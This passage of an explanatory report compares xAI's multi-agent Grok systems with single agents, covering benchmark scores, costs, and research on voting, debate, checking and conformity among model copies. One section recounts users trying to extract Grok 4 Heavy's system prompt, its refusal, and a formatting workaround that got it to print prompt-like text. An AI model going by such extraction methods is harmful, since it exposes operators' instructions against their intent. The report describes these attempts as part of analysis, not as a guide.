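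Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix was not convinced, because OpenAI had published 64-attempt scores for its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat them with a single attempt. That comparison put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas xAI's favoured Grok 3.

The objection seems right, although xAI had labelled the score and also published the single-attempt results. The ranking of xAI's own models at the competition depended on the method, since the mini version led with one attempt and trailed with 64. Users may also never have received the 64-attempt version. According to the announcement, they press a "Think" button to make Grok 3 reason, and nothing in it suggests that the button started 64 attempts.

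### The "study group" in Grok 4 Heavy

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) attributes Grok 4 Heavy to progress on "parallel test-time compute", which lets Grok "consider multiple hypotheses at once". A picture of the progress screen lists Agent 1, Agent 2 and Agent 3, each with about ten minutes left. The announcement doesn't specify how many agents there were in total, how they compared their work or which of them wrote the answer.

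During the launch livestream, Musk likened Grok 4 Heavy to a "study group" whose agents "do work independently, and then they compare their work", according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. He said that often only one agent found the solution and then shared it with the others.

This would explain why, as Musk also said, the agents didn't choose an answer by majority vote. If only one agent is right, a vote discards its answer. Comparing notes can save that answer, but only if the other agents recognise it as correct. They often can in mathematics, where a clever step may be hard to find but easy to check. But they may have no quick way to check a sales figure from an obscure website.

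Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) reported that access to Heavy cost $300 a month through a new plan, SuperGrok Heavy. Grok 4 itself cost $30 a month, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

### How much better did Heavy do?

The best-known comparison between Heavy and ordinary Grok 4 comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives the scores xAI presented at the launch. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools such as web search and code, while Heavy scored 44.4%.

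How much Heavy's extra agents improved its score depends on whether Heavy also had tools. If it did, the agents added 5.8 percentage points, less than half of the 13.2 points that tools added to the single model. If it didn't, they added 19 points. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* says that Heavy had no tools. This is probably a mistake, because the chart of the full test in xAI's announcement is labelled "with Python and Internet tools", and Scientific American presents Heavy's score as a further step up from Grok 4 with tools.

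xAI also called Heavy the first model to score 50% on the exam. That claim rests on a score of 50.7% on the questions that contain only text, and the full test also includes questions with images. A reader who set 50.7% beside Grok 4's 38.6% would therefore overstate the gain, since the two scores come from different sets of questions.

Even the smaller gain of 5.8 points is worth having on a test this hard, but it doesn't show that Heavy did better because its agents compared their work. Heavy also used more computation on each question, and xAI did not publish a score for the same number of agents choosing an answer by simple vote.

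### What outsiders could see of Heavy

Within days of the launch, people were trying to get Heavy to reveal its system prompt, which might have explained how the agents worked together. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) relays an anonymous user's report that Heavy spent 98 seconds on the request and then replied that it could not show the prompt. When the user asked whether its instructions told it to keep the prompt secret, it answered yes. This was surprising because Babuschkin had earlier written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do.

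The refusal may not have been deliberate. Willison later added that the website might have failed to display the prompt because of its formatting. Another user had worked around this by asking for the formatting marks to be replaced, and after five minutes Heavy produced text that looked like a system prompt. However, Heavy could search the web, so it might have found the published prompt for ordinary Grok 4 and repeated it. Willison concluded that xAI had disclosed too little about how Heavy produced its answers to settle the matter.

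Outsiders know more about how Grok 4.20's team works, thanks to the archived prompt in *Grok 4.2*.

### Heavy and Grok 4.20 compared

| | Grok 4 Heavy (July 2025) | Grok 4.20 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Three in xAI's picture; total not published | Four in the standard mode |
| Names | Agent 1, Agent 2, Agent 3 | Grok, Harper, Benjamin, Lucas |
| Communication | After working independently, according to Musk | At any time, by message |
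| Who writes the answer | Not published | Grok, the leader agent |
| Access | SuperGrok Heavy plan | SuperGrok and Premium+ plans |
| Price | $300 a month | Part of the cheaper plans; Grok 4 cost $30 a month in 2025 |

For most users, the price was probably the most important change. xAI had sold Heavy as a premium product for difficult problems, and seven months later it offered four agents on its ordinary paid plans. Grok 4.20 was presumably faster too, because few people would wait ten minutes for an everyday answer. The 200-second limit on waiting for teammates is consistent with that.

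The difference in communication is less certain than it appears in the table, which compares a few remarks by Musk at a launch event with detailed instructions for software. Heavy's agents may have exchanged messages earlier than he implied, since xAI's March advertisement also called Grok 4.20's agents "independent". If Musk's description is accurate, Heavy gave each agent more time to reach its own conclusion before the others could influence it.

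### Choosing four agents or sixteen

Developers using xAI's own SDK set the number of Grok 4.20 agents to 4 or 16 with the `agent_count` parameter. The OpenAI and Vercel SDKs have no such parameter, so xAI uses their reasoning effort setting to choose the number of agents.

The four effort levels correspond to only two team sizes. The guide mentions no difference between "low" and "medium", or between "high" and "extra high". It also doesn't explain whether each agent in the larger team reasons for longer, or whether the only change is the twelve extra agents.

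xAI's example for the larger team asks for a comparison of three programming languages, Rust, Go and Haskell, on memory safety, handling simultaneous tasks, developers' productivity and the maturity of the available tools. With three languages and four criteria, there are twelve combinations to investigate, so sixteen agents could each take a part and leave a few to check the results. On a question with one narrow answer, many of them would be doing the same search. The guide warns that the larger team is slower and uses "significantly more tokens" than the smaller one.

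Grok 4.6 also has a reasoning effort setting, with low, medium, high and extra high levels, but xAI does not link these levels to a number of agents in its release notes. A developer who switched from Grok 4.20's team to Grok 4.6 and left the effort on "high" would probably go from sixteen agents to one, and might not notice because the setting has the same name.

### Is the sixteen-agent setting the same as Grok 4.20 Heavy?

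The Grok app also had a more powerful mode called Grok 4.20 Heavy. On 19 March, Musk urged people to try it, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Verdent describes Heavy as the sixteen-agent version of the same design, for people who pay $300 a month, and quotes Musk calling it "extremely fast for deep analysis". xAI's developer guide does not mention Heavy.

Verdent is weak evidence on its own, because its writer could easily have seen a sixteen-agent setting in the developer guide and assumed it was Heavy. The February post that OKX copied is more useful. Its author had been testing Heavy in the app and listed sixteen agents about three weeks before xAI released the multi-agent version to developers. The number therefore probably did not come from the developer version, and xAI's later choice of the same number is unlikely to be a coincidence.

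The developer setting and the app's Heavy mode are probably the same basic system, but developers have to turn on search themselves, and xAI could have given the app different instructions or time limits.

The agents' roles are much more doubtful than their number. According to the OKX post, Luna covers space exploration and futurism, Elizabeth covers ethics and policy, and Noah covers long-term innovation. It is hard to see what Luna would contribute to a comparison of Rust and Haskell, for example. Many members of a permanent team with such narrow specialities would be idle on most questions unless they worked outside those specialities.

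### Did later Grok models keep the team?

xAI does not appear to have offered developers a team version of any later model. Tech Dev Notes' *Docs update (content restored to a previously published state)* (2026), which records changes to the company's documentation, describes the price list of 13 July. It contained three versions of Grok 4.20, including the multi-agent one, but only one version each of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. A multi-agent version of either newer model should have appeared there, since xAI lists Grok 4.20's team as a separate model.

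SpaceXAI presented Grok 4.6 as a single model that can work on a long task by itself. Its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), says the model "stays with complex tasks across many steps", such as researching a topic or building an application. The company also noticed the model testing and checking its own work more often during longer tasks. Commentators had described checking as one of the jobs of Grok 4.20's sub-agents, but a model that checks itself may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

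There is less evidence about Grok 4.7, which came out in September. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists it without a multi-agent version, but the page also omits the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, which certainly exists, so it would probably omit a new one too. The list of announcements on SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) describes Grok 4.7 as "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models". Running four agents on every request would make that speed and price harder to achieve, which weakly suggests that Grok 4.7 normally uses a single agent.

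It is harder to tell what happened in the consumer app. xAI brought Grok 4.5 to the app in July and was still selling the SuperGrok Heavy plan in August. The announcements do not make clear whether the plan included a team of agents based on a newer model or whether subscribers were paying for other benefits, such as early access to new products.

Developers could still use Grok 4.20's team of agents in late November. xAI's product page for it uses the company name SpaceXSI, which Musk announced in October, so the page must have been updated after that. Enterprise DNA, which tracks AI models and their prices, recorded the team on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, until at least 25 November. xAI's release notes up to September list the retirement of an image model but not of this one.

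Judging by its developer products, xAI kept selling the fixed team of agents but did not extend it to its newer models. It has not said why, but the newer models may have been good enough alone, or the team may have been too expensive for what it added. Two of xAI's main products since then, Grok Build and Grok Bot, still use several agents, but in other ways.

### Several agents in Grok Build and Grok Bot

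Grok Build is a coding assistant that xAI released in May. It can run several sub-agents at once, and Amplifying's *Grok Build* explains that each works on a separate copy of the code. This prevents one agent from overwriting another's changes when both edit the same file. The problem hardly arises when agents only answer questions, because two agents can read the same web page without interfering with each other.

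In July, xAI added what it calls workflows. According to SpaceXSI's list of announcements, Grok Build writes a script that divides a task among "hundreds of parallel agents", checks the results and reports back. For example, a script for replacing an outdated command in 300 files could give each file to a different agent, then run the program's tests on all the changes. The script fixes the plan before most of the agents start, whereas Grok 4.20's agents can negotiate their work as they go.

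xAI published Grok Build's code in July, so anyone can read the instructions for its agents. Willison found the main system prompt in one file and different instructions for the sub-agents in another. In the archived Grok 4.20 prompt, by contrast, xAI tells the leader that its teammates have the same prompt.

Grok Bot is further from the original idea because the owner decides how many Bots to have. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) gives the example of an engineering Bot that reproduces a product fault, files a report and hands the repair to a debugging Bot. Bots can also message one another or share a group chat, where they divide the work and ask their owner only for "judgment calls".

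In this example, the debugging Bot takes over where the engineering Bot stops. This is useful for finishing a long job, but it protects less against mistakes than having both Bots examine the fault separately. If the engineering Bot misdescribes the fault, the debugging Bot may repair the wrong thing.

The company has mostly described how its own staff use Bots. Bloomberg's *SpaceXAI unveils Grok bot to work like a team of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Bots found new customers and drafted emails overnight for the sales team, and collected receipts for the finance team. These examples show that several agents can take on different office tasks, but not that a team answers a question more accurately than one agent.

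### OpenAI lets the model decide

OpenAI offers developers a multi-agent feature in which the number of agents is not fixed in advance. A request starts with one root agent, which can create sub-agents, give them tasks and combine their results into the final answer. Sub-agents can also create sub-agents. By default, at most three sub-agents can be active at once. Developers can raise this limit, and OpenAI sets no limit on the total number created during a request.

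Counting the root agent, this default allows up to four agents to work at the same time, the same number as in Grok 4.20's standard team. But OpenAI's root agent can also answer alone, for example when a developer asks for the difference between TCP and UDP, whereas xAI's version starts at least four agents. Developers can also tell OpenAI's root agent not to create sub-agents unless the user asks for them.

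The weakness of this approach is that the root agent has to judge how difficult a question is before it has done much work on it. For example, someone might ask when a company was founded without mentioning that it had merged with an older one. The question looks easy enough for one agent, so the root agent might never call other agents. A fixed team would use four agents regardless of how hard the question looked. That may be the best argument for xAI's design, although it means running three unnecessary agents on every question that really is easy.

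The two companies also differ in how they expect agents to share the work. OpenAI recommends its feature for tasks that divide into separate parts, and gives each sub-agent a limited task so that unrelated material doesn't distract it. In one of its examples, three agents review a code change, one looking for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests. If the security agent overlooks a flaw, the other two probably won't notice it, because they are looking for something else. Grok 4.20's agents probably all see the whole question, so they have more chances to catch one another's mistakes but also to duplicate one another's work. But OpenAI also suggests using sub-agents to try different approaches to the same problem, and Grok's agents can divide up a question by messaging one another.

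OpenAI advises developers to use one agent instead of several when a task is small, when each step depends on the one before, or when several agents would need to change the same thing. xAI's guide helps developers choose between four agents and sixteen but doesn't cover when to use only one.

Developers can also see more of what OpenAI's agents do than of what Grok 4.20's do. The sample programs in OpenAI's guide label each piece of output with the name of the agent that produced it, and one program prints the sub-agents' text as it arrives. The agents' private reasoning is encrypted, but a researcher could still record which sub-agent found a fact and whether the root agent used it. This is impossible with Grok 4.20 because xAI encrypts all of its sub-agents' work.

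## Why might four agents make fewer mistakes than one?

Four agents could make fewer mistakes than one for three reasons. If they attempt a question separately, three right answers can outweigh one wrong one. If one agent drafts an answer, the others can check it. If they divide up a search, they can find more of the evidence. Grok 4.20's agents could do any of these by messaging one another, but xAI has not published how often they do each. There is no evidence that the agents vote, so calculations based on voting are only a reference point for how much separate attempts could help.

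### Voting on separate attempts

The vote used for Grok 3's 64-attempt scores is an older method called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 40 attempts at each problem. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and four agents answer it independently. The majority wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

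| Agents who are right | Probability if each is right 80% of the time | Probability if each is right 40% of the time | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.8⁴ = 40.96% | 0.4⁴ = 2.56% | 100% |
| Three | 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 40.96% | 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 = 15.36% | 100% |
| Two | 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 15.36% | 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 34.56% | 50% |
| One or none | 2.72% | 47.52% | 0% |

If each agent is right 80% of the time, the vote of four is right 89.6% of the time (40.96% with all four right, 40.96% with three right, and half of the 15.36% that are ties). That cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Three agents would do just as well (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 is also 89.6%), because a fourth vote can change the result only by turning a 2–1 majority into a tie, and this happens to right and wrong majorities equally often.

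If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 2.56% + 15.36% + 17.28% = 35.2%, which is worse than asking one agent. Voting makes the group more likely than a single agent to choose the answer that agents give most often, which here is the wrong one.

Less accurate agents can still benefit from voting when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong votes can split. If an agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote among four such agents is right 48.6% of the time. This helps explain why self-consistency works well in mathematics, where different mistakes often lead to different numbers.

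*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on questions whose answers a program can't easily check. Five open models each answered every question 25 times. On BoolQ, a set of factual true-or-false questions, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left another's at 69.9%. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time. Voting left all five models below 30%, and three did slightly worse than with single answers. With so few questions the small differences mean little, but voting over 25 answers clearly didn't make usually wrong models reliable.

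### Mistakes that the copies share

The 89.6% figure depends on the agents' mistakes being unrelated, which is unlikely for four copies of one model. Suppose that in half of cases their shared training leads all four to the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time, and that in the other half they answer independently. The vote is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of cases, which is half the improvement over a single agent.

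Adding more agents would not help much. Sixteen agents would reach 89.8% under the same assumptions, and no number could pass 90%, because in the shared half of cases the agents are either all right or all wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that extra votes can't correct the cases in which most of a committee is wrong together.

A standard formula treats n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always coincide) as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.3, four agents are equivalent to 2.1 independent voters and sixteen to 2.9. At 0.1, as *Odds Law* notes, even a thousand are equivalent to only about ten. The formula describes how much the vote share varies and doesn't directly give the team's accuracy, but it is a good guide to when extra agents stop being useful.

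Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% would be expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% by chance). Models agreed more if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. Copies of a single model share both, so Grok's agents may well agree on mistakes even more often.

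More accurate models also had more of their errors in common. A stronger version of Grok would make fewer mistakes, but each copy might be worse at catching the mistakes the others still made.

When models make the same mistakes, their vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that option often won the vote.

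Repeated attempts expose one kind of hallucination. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked models the same questions in different formats, such as with the answer options reordered. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the models they tabulated changed their answers to more than half of the questions, although their overall accuracy barely moved. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, they changed only about a fifth. An agent that invents a date at random will probably disagree with its teammates, which signals that the date may be wrong. But if all four agents learned the same myth in training, they will agree on it, and the myth will seem to have been confirmed.

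Giving agents different methods did not clearly improve accuracy in one test. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) used 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each and a weighted vote. With identical instructions, the system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With strategies such as working backwards or starting with small cases mixed in, it solved between 38 and 40, which is within the normal variation between runs.

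Nitarach concludes that the strategies had nothing to improve because the attempts' errors were already unrelated. But the calculation behind this conclusion can't show whether the errors were related. It leaves out problems on which every attempt failed, and for the rest its formula always gives −1/(n − 1), whatever the attempts did. The strategies may have failed simply because they were worse.

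### Checking a draft

Checking differs from voting because one agent with a good objection can be enough to change the answer. Suppose Grok's draft answers are wrong 20% of the time, and three teammates check each draft independently. Each teammate catches half of the wrong drafts and disputes 5% of the correct ones.

A wrong draft goes undetected only if all three teammates miss the error, which happens 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Undetected errors therefore fall to 20% × 12.5% = 2.5% of all drafts. But at least one teammate disputes a correct draft 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the time, so 80% × 14.3% = 11.4% of all drafts are correct but disputed.

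| Draft | Nobody objects | At least one agent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.5% of all drafts | 17.5% |
| Correct | 68.6% | 11.4% |

The leader receives an objection to 28.9% of its drafts, and about two in five of those drafts are correct. Whether checking helps depends on how the leader responds. If it ignores every objection, 20% of its answers are still wrong. If it always tells good objections from bad and repairs the wrong drafts, only 2.5% are wrong. If it accepts every objection, it spoils the correct drafts that received one, which make up 11.4% of all drafts. In that case, 13.9% of its answers are wrong even if it repairs every wrong draft its teammates caught. If it repairs only half of them, 22.7% are wrong, which is worse than not checking at all.

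The number of objections is a useful clue to whether a draft is wrong. In this example, a draft is wrong about 94% of the time when two or three teammates dispute it, compared with 41% when only one does. A leader that only counted objections would therefore do best to overrule a lone objector, but that is roughly the mistake Grok made with Benjamin's objection in the invented tram example. To do better, the leader has to examine the objection itself.

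These figures also assume that the three checkers work independently. If they all miss the same errors, the undetected share rises from 2.5% to 10%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that such overlap is common. The nine judges were models from seven families, and one of their tasks was to decide how two sentences relate logically. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent judges.

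A checker may also share the mistake it is supposed to find. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, wrong answers that matched its own were marked correct. This especially inflated the scores of models from the same company, and it would presumably inflate the score of a copy of the same model even more.

Some evidence suggests that a better lead agent can get better results from the same team. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave a lead agent a fixed set of steps: review what the workers have found, list the options, weigh the resources each would take, then assign the next job. On a benchmark of rebuilding computer programs, this system passed an average of 71.5% of tests, compared with 63.7% when a lead agent with the same workers and the same limit on model calls chose each action in one go. In most settings, the workers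 produced a correct solution more often, but the lead agent's ability to pick it improved unevenly.

### Dividing up a search

Many factual questions depend on finding the right document, and only one agent has to find it. If each of four agents has an independent 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. The successful agent might well lose a vote against the others, but it can send the leader a link to the document.

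Search may be the most promising way for four copies of one model to help one another, because it brings in information that the model didn't learn in training. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues limit their negative conclusion because they expect that search, tools or human feedback could make extra attempts useful again.

In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained a model to design a team of agents for each question. On BrowseComp+, a test that requires many searches, the model learned to run three or four searches in parallel and have another agent combine the results. The teams answered 11.0% of questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for a single research agent. Both scores are low, and the teams probably did more searching in total, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching rather than from teamwork.

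In a separate set of controlled puzzles, Ke and colleagues found that a team of weak agents usually beat one weak agent, except when each step depended on the one before. With a stronger model in the team, most of the advantage disappeared, except in a test where the researchers planted false notes among the instructions. The single agent tended to accept the notes and scored close to zero, while the team did much better. But this comparison overstates the team's advantage, because its organiser, unlike the single agent, had trained on puzzles with planted notes.

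Dividing the work also means giving up some of the protection that voting and checking offer, since each document then has only one reader.

### Does discussion add anything to separate attempts?

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that discussion between agents reduces mistakes. Three copies of a ChatGPT model debated each question over two rounds. On arithmetic problems, one agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and the debate 81.8%. On school mathematics, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the margins of error for the vote and the debate overlapped.

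They also tested something closer to hallucination by asking for short biographies of 524 computer scientists. Debate raised accuracy from 66.0% to 73.8%, partly because the agents disagreed about doubtful facts and then left them out. They didn't compare debate with a majority vote on this task because it is hard to take one on a biography.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Debate or Vote*, with less encouraging results. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. The researchers compared a vote on the copies' first answers with several kinds of debate.

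| Average accuracy on the seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates did no better. When every Qwen agent could read all the others' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. With a larger Qwen model, voting also matched or narrowly beat every kind of debate on two of the tests.

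The arrangement most like Grok 4.20's did worst. In each round, a central agent combined the others' answers and wrote a new one. With Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 65.5% after two rounds, below a single agent. Most of the drop was in mathematics, and on the medical questions it beat the vote by 81.6% to 79.4%. These were small models without Grok's tools, and a leader that reasons at length should be much less likely to get a calculation wrong when its teammates got it right. But the result shows that a leader can lose correct answers that a simple vote would have kept.

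Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, which treats an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose an agent has three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads a teammate's answer and adds one mark for that answer. If the teammate is also right 60% of the time, the agent's belief in the right answer becomes 4/6 with probability 60% and 3/6 with probability 40%. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 60%, the same as before. They prove that belief in the right answer is a martingale throughout such a debate, meaning that it can change at each step but stays the same on average.

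The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. An agent that can recognise a sound argument should move towards the truth more often than away from it. Du and colleagues found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which is hard to explain if the agents were only counting. Whether discussion reduces mistakes therefore depends mainly on how well a model judges an argument it didn't think of, and current reasoning models are probably much better at this than the models in either study.

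Another experiment in *Debate or Vote* shows how much debate could help if agents judged answers well. The researchers used the answer key to stop any agent from abandoning a correct answer. Five rounds of debate then averaged 82.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, six points above the vote. In ordinary debates, the agents had also found correct answers but talked one another out of them.

### Giving way to a confident majority

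*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how often models give up their own answer for a group's. The researchers gave 12 open models questions with a single correct answer, along with the answers of seven supposed participants who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to the group's answer in 13.3% of trials. One small model did so in 40.8% of trials, and no other exceeded 16.9%.

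When the participants were labelled as members of the model's own group, the rate rose to 16.7%, even though some of the groups were as meaningless as "blue" and "green". Adding one participant from that group who gave the correct answer only lowered the rate to 16.4%, whereas in people a single ally sharply reduces conformity.

Asking the models to reason step by step halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels. This is encouraging for Grok 4.20, whose agents reason before they answer and have three teammates rather than seven. But xAI's prompt presents the other agents as collaborators, and a teammate's message can arrive before an agent has reached its own conclusion.

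Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found similar pressure in real discussions. Teams of three or four agents solved puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. Success depended most on how strong the models were and how varied the team was. Showing agents one another's confidence made little difference. The best teams could overturn a wrong consensus, but majority pressure often stopped agents from correcting it. According to a summary in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), weak models corrected a mistaken position only 3.6% of the time. Grok is a leading model, but a team of four copies of it has little variety.

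An agent that switches to the majority's answer may still retain traces of its original answer internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models answering two-step questions, such as identifying a country and then naming its capital. Some agents that switched still represented the country behind their original answer. Artificially strengthening that representation brought the original answer back in two Qwen models, but not in a Gemma model.

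When the leader receives three matching messages, one agent may have reached the conclusion and the other two may have gone along with it. Grok could guard against this by asking each teammate for an answer before any of them has shared one, but the archived prompt does not tell it to.

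## Does a team beat a single model given the same computing budget?

In studies that give a single agent and a team the same computing budget, the single agent usually does about as well or better on questions that need one connected chain of reasoning. Teams do better on work that splits into separate searches. But many comparisons let the team use several times as much computation, so its better answers may come from the extra computation rather than from cooperation.

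### What Grok 4.20's team costs

xAI bills developers for every agent's tokens, so a request costs more when the team is larger. If one agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 4,000, the reading costs 1.25 cents and the writing costs 1 cent at the later of the model's two prices.

| Price per million tokens | One agent | Four agents | Sixteen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch: $2 input, $6 output | 4.4 cents | 17.6 cents | 70.4 cents |
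| Later: $1.25 input, $2.50 output | 2.25 cents | 9 cents | 36 cents |

These totals exclude fees for searches and other tools, and the cost of the agents' messages. If each agent in a team of four sends all its teammates two messages of 200 tokens, the messages add only about 1 cent at the later price. With sixteen agents, they add 13.6 cents, because each agent reads the messages of fifteen others.

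In practice, a four-agent team may not use exactly four times as much computing as one agent. Agents that divide up a search might each read less than a single agent would, but if all four open the same long report, the team processes it four times. xAI has not published the average ratio.

The closest measurements come from Anthropic, whose research system also has a lead agent and sub-agents. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic found that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many. The multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

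xAI's guide gives no response times either. Four agents working at once shouldn't take four times as long as one, since the user waits mainly for the slowest agent whose findings the leader needs. On a broad question, the team could even finish first. Four searches of 30 seconds take one agent two minutes if it runs them in turn, whereas four agents could finish them in 30 seconds and leave the leader to combine the results. Grok's agents can each run several searches at the same time, however, so a single agent could recover much of that advantage. On a question that needs only one search, the team can save no time and may lose some.

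### What would a fair comparison look like?

If four agents together cost 9 cents per question, the fair comparison is with one agent that can also spend 9 cents. That agent could reason for longer, open more pages, or answer the question four times and take a vote. If the team only beats an agent limited to 2.25 cents, it is better than that agent, but the reason could be the larger budget rather than teamwork.

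Researchers can make the budgets equal in tokens, steps or money, and the choice affects the result. They usually set a limit rather than an exact amount, so one system may stop well short of it. Outside testers can't set a limit for Grok 4.20's team, but they could run the team first, read its token total and give a single agent roughly the same number of tokens.

### Questions that connect several facts

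*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports one of the clearest tests with equal computing budgets. A multi-hop question requires a model to connect several facts, for example by finding a film's director, then the director's university, then the year the university opened. The researchers used two question collections, FRAMES and the four-step portion of MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all without search tools.

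They compared a single agent with five kinds of team:

- **Sequence:** a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each receive the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

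The agents in a team together had the same limit on thinking tokens as the single agent. The table gives average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
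| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The first row matters little, since 100 tokens leave hardly any room to reason. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every team by at least three points. At 10,000, three teams had almost caught up, including the one with roles, which most resembles popular descriptions of Harper, Benjamin and Lucas.

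Those teams used far more tokens to catch up. With a limit of 10,000 tokens for each system, Qwen3's single agent stopped after an average of 1,307 thinking tokens on FRAMES and got 26.3% of the questions right. The two teams used about four times as many tokens for almost the same accuracy. The team with roles used 4,850 and got 27.1%, and the ensemble used 5,571 and got 26.3%, the same as the single agent.

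The paper's title is still too sweeping. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9% at a limit of 5,000 tokens. Asking the single agent to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap. At 10,000 tokens, however, debate led even this version, 45.8% to 43.6%. Small differences deserve little weight, because a few of the published error ranges don't include the scores they belong to.

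The Gemini budgets are also hard to check. At the 10,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Google's software reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359.

### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let C be everything in a single agent's context, M the messages that a team would pass on instead, and Y the right answer. If the agents write M from C alone, then

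I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. Anyone with the full material could write the same summary and use it in the same way, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

The inequality holds for an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long or confusing contexts, so a message that leaves out the clutter may help them. The inequality also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has. Four agents with search tools might open documents that one agent never finds, although one agent with four times the budget could also have opened more.

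Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it gave its final answer, to see when a team might do better than a single agent. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent beat the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team won by 22.5% to 20.0%. When they instead added thirty irrelevant sentences, the single agent won by 25.6% to 23.3%. This test is probably closer to Grok's situation, since a web search is much more likely to return irrelevant pages than scrambled text.

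In the same study's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the sequential team on 72. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer had appeared in the team's reasoning but didn't reach its final answer. The team had explored more widely, mentioning about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent.

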